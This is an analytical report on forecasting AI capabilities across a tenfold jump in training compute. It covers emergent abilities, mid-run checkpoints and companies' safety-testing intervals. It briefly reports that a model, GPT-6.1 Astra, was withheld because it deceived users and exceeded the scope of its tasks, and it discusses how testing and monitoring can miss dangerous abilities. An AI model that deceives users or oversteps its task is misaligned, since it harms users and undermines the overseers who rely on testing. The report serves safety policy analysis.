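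The evidence for a jump is strongest for writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. For finding flaws, Epoch AI could not separate Mythos Preview's skill from the money available for the work. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of free software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *How good is Mythos?* also notes that the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, had completed 28 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish.

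*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model's general ability advanced by more than eight months' worth of progress in two months, which puts it about six months ahead of trend. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of the training run, so it is unclear whether a larger run explains the gain. Greenblatt guessed about 1e27 FLOP, based on the company's total supply of compute. According to the same analysis, that is roughly in line with the long-term trend in training compute.

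A comment on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a similar figure from electricity supply. A 300-megawatt share of a company's capacity would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either group could perform 4e20 operations a second at a lower precision than usual, or 1.3e27 FLOP over three months at 40 per cent of top speed. A run of this size was feasible at the time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took, or about 1.5e27 FLOP in total.

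The nearest Anthropic model with a published compute estimate is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5e26 FLOP, which Epoch AI calls speculative. Mythos Preview would then have used about seven times as much. At Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold a year, a sevenfold increase equals 8.6 months of progress, almost exactly what the analysis found. The inputs are too uncertain to give this match much weight. Both compute figures are guesses, and Anthropic may have enlarged its models between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, which would make the increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview less than sevenfold.

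Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, also suggests that the jump with Mythos Preview was a one-off gain from a larger model and not a lasting acceleration. Leaks had described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier of models larger than the Opus line. Anthropic then reported that Opus 4.7 was on the trend from before Mythos Preview, as a reader noted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The same reader said that Opus 4.7 may have stayed on trend only because Anthropic trained it to imitate Mythos Preview.

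Better figures may never appear. By October 2026, nobody had found a compute estimate for any of that year's closed frontier models, whose developers keep the parameters private. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications, included none up to 3 December either. Spending is better documented. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, a company could do a training run with ten times the compute within a year only by moving chips away from other work.

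### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run used more than 100,000 chips in Texas. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can each perform about 2.5e15 operations a second at the usual precision. OpenAI has not said how long the run took, but if 100,000 of these chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed, the total would be about 9e26 FLOP, or twice that of Grok 3. Later runs could be much larger, since OpenAI plans to have 400,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

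OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's test scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The differences are much more uneven than Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested when he called Astra a "generational leap".

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad average) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
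| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | 17.8% | 99.9% |

OpenAI changed two settings for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so the last comparison was not made under quite the same conditions. The exploit result is stronger evidence because OpenAI built that test from flaws discovered in the previous three months, which are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. The broad average rose by only 0.3 points, so anyone who watched it alone would have missed a sevenfold rise in the ability to attack newly discovered flaws.

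A high average does not guarantee useful work either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

### Conditions that no company has tried

Every large run so far was done by a company with rivals at a similar level. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When one company made a large step, others usually had models close behind, as OpenAI did when Mythos Preview appeared. Nobody has seen a tenfold step by a project that already had the best methods and no domestic competitor.

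Competition also affected how companies used their compute. OpenAI could have applied the new reinforcement learning to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because of pressure from competitors, and because a larger model would have needed more experiments, training data and time. A national project could take longer, so the results so far may understate what it could do with ten times the compute.

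Companies also chose steps they expected to work. Sevilla recalled an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described scaling as something of an art, in which developers learn to train larger models by increasing their size gradually. The models that outsiders can study come mostly from runs that went well, and a failed attempt at a much larger step might never become public.

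No company is known to have combined ten times the pre-training with ten times the reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 used more pre-training but little of the new reinforcement learning. Grok 4 used more reinforcement learning, but xAI did not claim a similar increase in pre-training. OpenAI says Astra reflects "big bets" on both but does not give the size of either.

Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If the gains add up, increasing both tenfold would be worth at least as much as increasing pre-training a hundredfold, or about 11 points on the index at the earlier rate. But post-training was a tiny part of the total at the time of that finding, and Grok 4's modest result suggests that the returns to post-training have since fallen. The combined gain could also exceed the sum if a larger pre-trained model learns more from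 each attempt at a task. For a model like Grok 4, which splits its compute about equally between pre-training and post-training, increasing both tenfold means a training run with ten times the compute.

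## Whether specific new abilities can be foreseen

GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, but this barely showed in average scores. People who fear consolidation are worried about abilities like this one. If a project could forecast them from the models it already had, it would lose little warning by skipping the intermediate models.

### Abilities that appeared with scale

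Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared the problem to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day. One task is a tiny part of what a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. Their clearest example was the addition of three-digit numbers. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent.

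In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extending smaller models' scores. Most researchers have used this definition since. The paper lists dozens of cases, with the training compute at which each ability appeared. GPT-3 could do three-digit addition at 2.3e22 FLOP, but addition with four or five digits took 3.1e23, about 13 times as much. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data can bring out an ability at a smaller scale, so a threshold from one company's models may not hold for another's.

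Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt included one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's basic design and suggested training a differently designed model of about the same size. Google later trained its PaLM models without that redesign, and performance jumped well above chance when training compute rose tenfold, from 3e23 to 3e24 FLOP. GPT-3's developers had studied their largest model's failure closely and still guessed wrong about what it lacked.

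### How scoring creates jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the main challenge to this picture. It argues that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as in the invented 100-step attack. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability *p*, and the test gives marks only for a perfect result, it scores *p*^10.

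| Success on each step | Steps right, on average | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 of 10 | 60% |

The middle column, which gives credit for partial success, rises steadily while the last stays close to zero and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues derived the same shape from the scaling laws. As the loss falls, the chance *p* of getting each fragment of an answer right rises smoothly. An answer that needs *n* correct fragments then scores about *p*^*n*, so longer answers produce sharper jumps. (The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they admitted is not quite true.)

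"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. Counting the wrong characters in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, turned the jump into a smooth improvement. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. As the table shows, a model that gets half the steps right completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of 100 questions will usually record a zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

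Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even while scores stayed near chance. They considered the explanation incomplete because some jumps occur in tasks with a single multiple-choice answer, where there is no chain of steps whose success rates multiply. They also could not predict from the loss the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

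All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right measure, as in the invented attack, where a single mistake ended the attempt. Schaeffer's argument is more useful as a method of forecasting. As with that attack, a developer could calculate a larger model's chance of completing a task, but only if it can test the steps separately on its current model and the error rate per step falls smoothly with compute, at a rate the developer knows.

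### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Continuous measures do not always improve smoothly as compute grows. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small language models on ten problems with exact solutions, such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. They measured the loss, a continuous measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. On six of the ten problems, the loss barely improved over a wide range of compute and then fell abruptly.

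Naidu and colleagues used simple classifiers to read information from the models' internal activity. They found that the models had learned useful parts of the solution, such as the digit to carry in addition, before the loss dropped. To check that these parts mattered, they erased the record of the carried digit in a model that could already add 16-digit binary numbers, and its loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03. Somebody who knew where to look inside the models would have had notice of the jump, even though the models' answers gave no sign of it.

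Other researchers have found different reasons for sudden gains. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that occur at the same point on several continuous measures. These experiments all use small models or artificial tasks, so they show that real jumps can happen but not how common they are in frontier models.

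Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size, differing only in their random starting values, tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it entirely. The proportion that succeed rises with size, so the ability grows gradually only when averaged over many models. A company usually trains a frontier model of a given size only once, so even the best forecast of whether it will have such an ability would be a probability.

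Researchers still disagree about whether abilities emerge suddenly, though the dispute has narrowed. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) concluded in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that continuous scoring smooths some jumps but not others. They also noted that Wei and colleagues had catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and that researchers have looked for an internal mechanism behind only a handful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still presents the suddenness as contested.

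### How far ahead each method can see

Extrapolation from small training runs can predict across the largest increases in compute. OpenAI based its predictions for GPT-4 on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, a far bigger gap than a tenfold increase would create. But as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains, extrapolation can predict much larger models' scores on a task only once models have begun to improve at it. If every existing model scores at chance, the method gives no indication of when, or whether, scores will rise.

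Forecasts based on trends in test scores have a similar weakness. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of predicting scores and checked them against past results for 38 models. The most accurate method predicted a measure of a model's general ability from its release date, then used that to predict its test score. On frontier models it was off by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the best method that started from training compute.

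Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single number accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in test scores, so one general measure works fairly well. Because it misses the other 20 per cent, one ability could still get far ahead of the rest.

Their forecasts for January 2026 also depend considerably on the software around a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programming faults, they expected 54 per cent from models with simple tools and 87 per cent from models with the best available tools. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected 55 and 66 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored about 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with their own simple software and 62 per cent with the best publicly available software.

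Release date is a useful predictor because compute and algorithms usually improve together over time. A training run with ten times the compute would break that link. A forecaster could compensate by reading the trend about ten months further along, the equivalent of ten times the compute at Greenblatt's rate. That would give a reasonable estimate for tests on which several models already score well above zero.

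Snell and colleagues took on the harder case of abilities that no existing model shows. They used fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of one task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it. The more examples a model gets, the weaker it can be. They described a model's score on a task with the formula

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *A* is how quickly it rises after that. They then measured how *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, and extended the pattern down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of how good a model must be before it acquires the ability without fine-tuning.

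The researchers fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four tests. They then withheld the more advanced copies to find out how early the method works. On a general-knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems, the method could predict the ability from models with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability first appeared. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models with about half that compute.

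None of these ranges covers a tenfold increase in compute. To forecast an ability that appears only at ten times the old frontier's compute, a developer would first need a model trained with 2.3 times as much compute as the old frontier for the best of the four tests, and 5.3 times as much for the worst. A developer that jumped directly to ten times would skip these intermediate models.

The method may also be weaker for the abilities that matter most. Snell and colleagues warned that fine-tuning on one task may help less when a model has to combine many skills, as it does when acting as an agent. They tried the method on a difficult programming test on which all three of Meta's Llama 2 models scored close to zero, and predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, nearly five times the size of the largest model. They had no model that large to check the prediction.

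Researchers have also tried to forecast behaviour that a finished model shows only rarely. Suppose each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. A test of 900 queries would catch the problem less than 1 per cent of the time, but the chance of it appearing at least once in 90,000 queries from the public would be 59 per cent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the bad result, even if it had not yet done so. They then used the ten riskiest queries to predict how the highest such probability would rise with the number of queries.

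"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested forecasts of the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the method works for up to a thousandfold increase in queries to one model. It does not cover increases in training compute. The method could reveal some rare failures of a model trained with ten times the compute before its release, but it cannot predict the new model's abilities from its predecessor.

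The most recent method is to monitor training for early signs of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small transformers to acquire induction, the skill of recognising a sequence from earlier in a text and continuing it in the same way. A simpler component, which uses the preceding fragment of text, forms first. In 30 networks that differed only in their random starting values, this component gave a median of 975 training steps' notice, or about 15 per cent of the run. The loss curve also predicted which networks would learn the skill first, but gave only 50 steps' notice.

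Howe then tried to make his own method fail. He designed an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful for other reasons, and ten networks that could not learn induction. All ten set off the alarm. Adding a second signal, based on the networks' behaviour, removed the false alarms. Over 80 runs, the warning typically came after 84 per cent of the training a network needed to acquire the skill. At that rate, if an ability arrived on day 80 of training, the warning would come around day 67.

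That might be enough time to stop a run and test the model. But induction is unusual in having a well-understood precursor, and Howe says most abilities that worry people do not have one. He worked alone with a single graphics card and does not claim the method would work on a frontier model.

| Method | What it forecasts | How far ahead | What it needs for a tenfold run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from small runs | Loss, and abilities that smaller models already show | 1,000 times the compute | Existing models |
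| Trends in test scores | Tests on which several models already do well | One to two years | Existing models and a correction for size |
| Fine-tuning weaker models | When a missing ability will appear | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | A model at 2.3 to 5.3 times the old frontier's compute |
| Sampling one model repeatedly | Rare behaviour in wide use | 100 to 1,000 times the queries | The finished model |
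| Watching for an internal precursor | When one known ability will appear | About 1.2 times the training steps | The run itself, well under way |

All of these methods can forecast only abilities that someone has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues noted that neither developers nor users know most of what a large model can do, because some abilities are discovered only when somebody happens to enter the right input. They mentioned a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, which players found they could steer to any subject.

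### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 should have been easier to foresee, because the test and its scores were public. The test consists of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), and that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent by September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which includes features that OpenAI designed for managing the information a model keeps in view.

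The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend of 14. At that rate, the index would have gained about eight points in the six months when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent.

Epoch AI's formula implies that ln(score / (1 − score)) rises by a fixed amount, *a*, for each point of model capability, and that *a* differs from test to test. For the original ARC-AGI puzzles, where a ten-point gain takes a model from 25 to 72 per cent, *a* is about 0.2. At the same rate, an eight-point gain would have raised the best ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. For that gain to raise the score to 62.7 per cent, *a* would have to be about 0.73, or three and a half times as large.

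A forecaster who had known the value of *a* in March could therefore have predicted the September result quite well. But every model scored close to zero on the test in March, and nobody can estimate *a* from scores that low. The formula may also be wrong for this test. Developers might have trained their models on similar puzzles once the test was public, in which case part of the rise reflects a decision to work on the problem rather than a general gain in ability. A forecaster would have had to predict that decision too, just as anyone forecasting a national project's skill at cyberattacks would have to guess how much of its training would go to them.

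At Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in six months. A training run with ten times the compute would exceed that growth in one step, even without better algorithms. People who followed ARC-AGI-3 did at least see scores rise in stages, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), six weeks before Astra. Without that model and others like it, the last result before Astra's 62.7 per cent would have been 0.5 per cent.

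## The intermediate steps inside a tenfold run

Outsiders saw ARC-AGI-3 scores rise in stages because companies finished and released several models in those six months. Premise 3 is that a project going straight to a tenfold run would skip models of that kind. This is not obvious, because developers train many small models before a large run, and the large run itself passes through every smaller amount of compute. The premise holds only if people can learn much less from those small and partly trained models than from a finished model of intermediate size.

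### How developers prepare a large run

A design mistake in a 100-day run can waste months of work by the whole cluster, so developers look for mistakes on a small scale first. They begin with experiments that use a tiny fraction of the planned compute to help choose the model's structure, the mixture of training data, and settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. They then train a series of test models of increasing size and check that the losses follow the scaling-law formula. If the largest test model does worse than the formula predicts, something in the design fails as models grow, and finding this at a hundredth of the full size takes much less compute than finding it in the full run.

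The developers next do a trial, which engineers call a derisking run, on much of the hardware that the main run will use. It tests whether tens of thousands of chips can work together for days, and whether training resumes cleanly after some of them fail. Throughout the main run, the developers save checkpoints so that if something breaks down, they lose hours of work rather than weeks.

Each of these steps depends on the results of the one before, so extra chips do little to shorten the sequence. Berg and Ho listed this as an obstacle to the very fast scaling they had calculated. They suggested that it might partly explain why the GPT-4.5 run, in which OpenAI was also aiming for a tenfold increase, took longer and much more human effort than expected. They give no figure for the delay, so the example shows only that 100 days of computing can mean a good deal more than 100 days between the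 decision and the finished model.

Preparing for a tenfold run need not produce any of the missing models between the old frontier and the new one. If the project does trial runs with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the main run's compute, together they add 11 per cent to the compute used, and the largest uses only as much as the old frontier model did.

In Berg and Ho's 500-fold run, by contrast, a trial with a tenth of the compute would use 50 times as much as the old frontier model, so engineers would create a very large intermediate model just by being cautious. But they might stop the trial as soon as the hardware worked and never turn the result into a usable model.

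### From day 10 to day 100

Suppose the project's cluster finishes a tenfold run in 100 days at constant speed. It reaches the old frontier's compute on day 10, twice that on day 20, four times on day 40 and eight times on day 80. If companies kept enlarging their biggest runs fivefold a year, each doubling would take about 157 days.

| Compute, relative to the old frontier | Days in the tenfold run | Days at fivefold growth a year |
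|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 times | 10 | 157 |
| 2 to 4 times | 20 | 157 |
| 4 to 8 times | 40 | 157 |
| 8 to 10 times | 20 | 51 |
| Whole range | 90 | 522 (about 17 months) |

The run speeds up the first doubling of compute most, so the start leaves the least time for early warning. The first doubling beyond the old frontier happens about 16 times as fast as it would in the market, while the doubling from four to eight times the old frontier happens only about four times as fast.

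Testing also takes time. If a full set of safety tests takes three weeks, the results for the day-20 checkpoint arrive on day 41, when the run has used more than four times the old frontier's compute. The results for the day-40 checkpoint arrive on day 61, and those for the day-80 checkpoint arrive on day 101, after the run has ended.

The project could avoid this by pausing at each test point until the results came in. Three pauses of three weeks each would lengthen the run to 163 days, although the chips could do other work in the meantime. Pausing is not technically hard. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a system that can halt the output of models in its research programme within 35 seconds of a command.

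### What a checkpoint lacks

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually larger than a finished model trained with the same compute, and has read less text. Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text the model reads. Developers usually increase both together, so when compute rises tenfold, each rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The model in a tenfold run has about 3.2 times as many parameters as the old frontier model from the first day. On day 10 it has used the same compute as the old frontier model but read about a third as much text.

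The effect on the loss depends on how parameters and text contribute to it. Suppose that half the old frontier model's reducible loss falls with the number of parameters and half with the amount of text, each to the power of −0.3. When both grow together, the reducible loss falls with compute to the power of −0.15, as in the earlier example of a scaling law. If a model has *m* times too many parameters for its compute and has read *m* times too little text, its reducible loss is higher by a factor of

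(*m*^0.3 + *m*^(−0.3)) / 2.

The table shows what this gives for the checkpoints, with every quantity relative to the old frontier model.

| Day | Compute used | Text read | Text read by a model designed for that compute | Compute of a finished model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

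With these invented figures, the day-10 checkpoint is only as good as a finished model trained with two-thirds of its compute, but by day 40 the difference is small. Real checkpoints would do somewhat worse, because developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, and earlier checkpoints miss the resulting drop in loss. Even so, the mismatch between model size and data is a serious objection only to the early checkpoints.

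The lack of post-training is a bigger problem. Without it, a model does not reliably follow instructions or work through long tasks, so a test of its hacking skills would understate what the finished model can do. Tests of later checkpoints can be misleading too, as they were for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Testers can copy a checkpoint and post-train the copy, but this takes a lot of compute if post-training uses as much as pre-training, as it did for Grok 4. If a tenfold run splits its compute equally between the two, pre-training occupies the first 50 days. The test points at two and four times the old frontier's compute fall within that period, when the project has nothing close to a usable assistant. The first version that could work as an agent appears after day 50, after pre-training with ten times as much compute as the old frontier model's pre-training used.

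Reinforcement learning then provides better test points. The run matches the old frontier model's amount of reinforcement learning on day 55, then reaches twice that amount on day 60, four times on day 70 and eight times on day 90. Checkpoints from this stage can follow instructions and use tools, so they resemble finished models much more closely than earlier checkpoints do. But they all share the same very large pre-trained base, so if the danger comes from the size of that base, even the earliest of them may already be dangerous.

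Developers can also make several finished models from one base. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users more than its predecessor and exceeded the scope of its tasks. The company hopes to use the same base for further reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A national project could plan to finish a version with little reinforcement learning before going further.

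Finally, nobody has used a mid-run checkpoint for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The staff saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. Testers could not have written those tests beforehand because they did not know what to look for. A checkpoint that only testers see is unlikely to produce this kind of evidence.

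Companies can narrow the gap by letting more people work with checkpoints. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it spent several months giving more than 100 outside testers copies of the model from different stages of training, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations access to training checkpoints and unreleased models. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A four-month review that began on the first day of a 100-day training run would end about three weeks after the run finished.

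### Test points in company rules

Company safety policies typically call for tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some companies have set an evaluation interval, the growth in effective compute after which they must test again. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists the intervals of three companies. OpenAI also required new tests after any algorithmic breakthrough.

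| Company | Interval | Test points inside a tenfold run | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 times | 2, 4 and 8 times the old frontier | 20, 40 and 80 |
| Anthropic | 4 times | 4 times | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times | 6 times | 60 |

Better algorithms would add test points and make them come earlier. If the project's algorithms were also three times as efficient, effective compute would rise thirtyfold. OpenAI's interval would then give four interior test points and Anthropic's two, while Google DeepMind's would still give one. The first doubling would come on day 7.

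Hastings-Woodhouse recommended that technical teams in a government-led project of this kind report to its leadership on regular dates (such as every quarter), after each fixed increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. In a 100-day run, the quarterly report would fall around day 91, so nearly all the warning would have to come from the other two kinds of report.

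Anthropic has since moved away from compute intervals. Its earlier policy also called for a buffer, so that a model that passed its tests should remain below the dangerous level even if effective compute grew sixfold. A tenfold run would use up that buffer on day 60. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. The best forecasts of missing abilities cover a similar or shorter range. Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months so that its teams would not rush the work of drawing out a model's full abilities.

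Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering models it has released and some that only its own staff use. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

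The reporting rules have no trigger based on a multiple of compute. A 100-day run could therefore start and finish between two reports, and if the company deployed no checkpoint internally, the rules would not require a published analysis of the run. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a danger sign only where automated research is a plausible cause, so a jump that came from extra chips would not count.

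The tests are also tied to weaker commitments than before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that in its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry, because if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

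OpenAI's more recent rules depend on what a model can do and how people use it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. At the High level a model needs safeguards before deployment, and at the Critical level it needs them during development too. Since November 2026 a model has also needed one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It is unclear whether the doubling rule still applies alongside these rules.

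The nearest replacement for an interval is a proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI admitted that AI developers cannot yet match that standard. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

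These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In a run that divides its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the first safety case would be due around day 50, when the project had already used five times the old frontier's compute. That timing may be reasonable, since a model learns to act as an agent mostly in reinforcement learning, but the base model would already exist when the managers made their decision.

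OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would have developers measure its capability thresholds partly by perplexity, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so developers can measure it on any checkpoint without post-training. The proposal could therefore add test points during pre-training.

In the earlier scaling-law example, perplexity falls from 5.5 to 4.5 when compute rises from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. If the whole run were pre-training, a perplexity threshold of 5.0 would stop it at around day 30. But perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this and said that values were hard to compare between companies, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

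Google DeepMind's interval was sixfold as of September 2025. Companies often revise such rules, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### The price of the missing models

A project that wanted finished intermediate models could train them first. A model with 3.2 times the old frontier's compute, halfway to tenfold in proportional terms, would take the same cluster about 32 days and add 32 per cent to the compute needed for the tenfold run. Models at two, four and eight times the old frontier would together use 14 times its compute, adding 140 days and 140 per cent.

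These training compute figures include post-training, but the project would also need time to test each model and let a limited group use it. The table allows 30 days for this (the time Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports) or 90 days (the upper end of the pause that Dario Amodei proposed to Congress).

| Intermediate models, relative to the old frontier | Extra compute | Total days with no waiting | Total days with 30 days after each | Total days with 90 days after each |
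|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.2 times | 32% | 132 | 162 | 222 |
| 4 times | 40% | 140 | 170 | 230 |
| 2 and 4 times | 60% | 160 | 220 | 340 |
| 2, 4 and 8 times | 140% | 240 | 330 | 510 |

Even the slowest of these schedules takes slightly less than the 522 days that companies would need at fivefold growth a year. A project could finish three intermediate models, wait a month after each, and still reach the tenfold run in under 11 months.

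The model at eight times the old frontier uses more than half the compute in the full series, and the project would lose least by leaving it out. It is nearly as large as the final model, and by day 80 a checkpoint from the main run has almost the same loss. Dropping it cuts the extra compute from 140 to 60 per cent.

These figures depend mostly on three assumptions. First, the extra days are proportional to the length of the main run, so a 200-day run would need 64 more days for the 3.2-times model. Second, the project trains one model at a time on the whole cluster. If it trained the 3.2-times model alongside the main run on a quarter of the chips, both would finish around day 132, too late for the smaller model to provide any warning of the larger one. Third, intermediate models only add delay. But the 3.2-times model could replace the 10-day trial run at the old frontier's size, which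 would reduce the delay to 22 days, and people could use it while the larger run continued.

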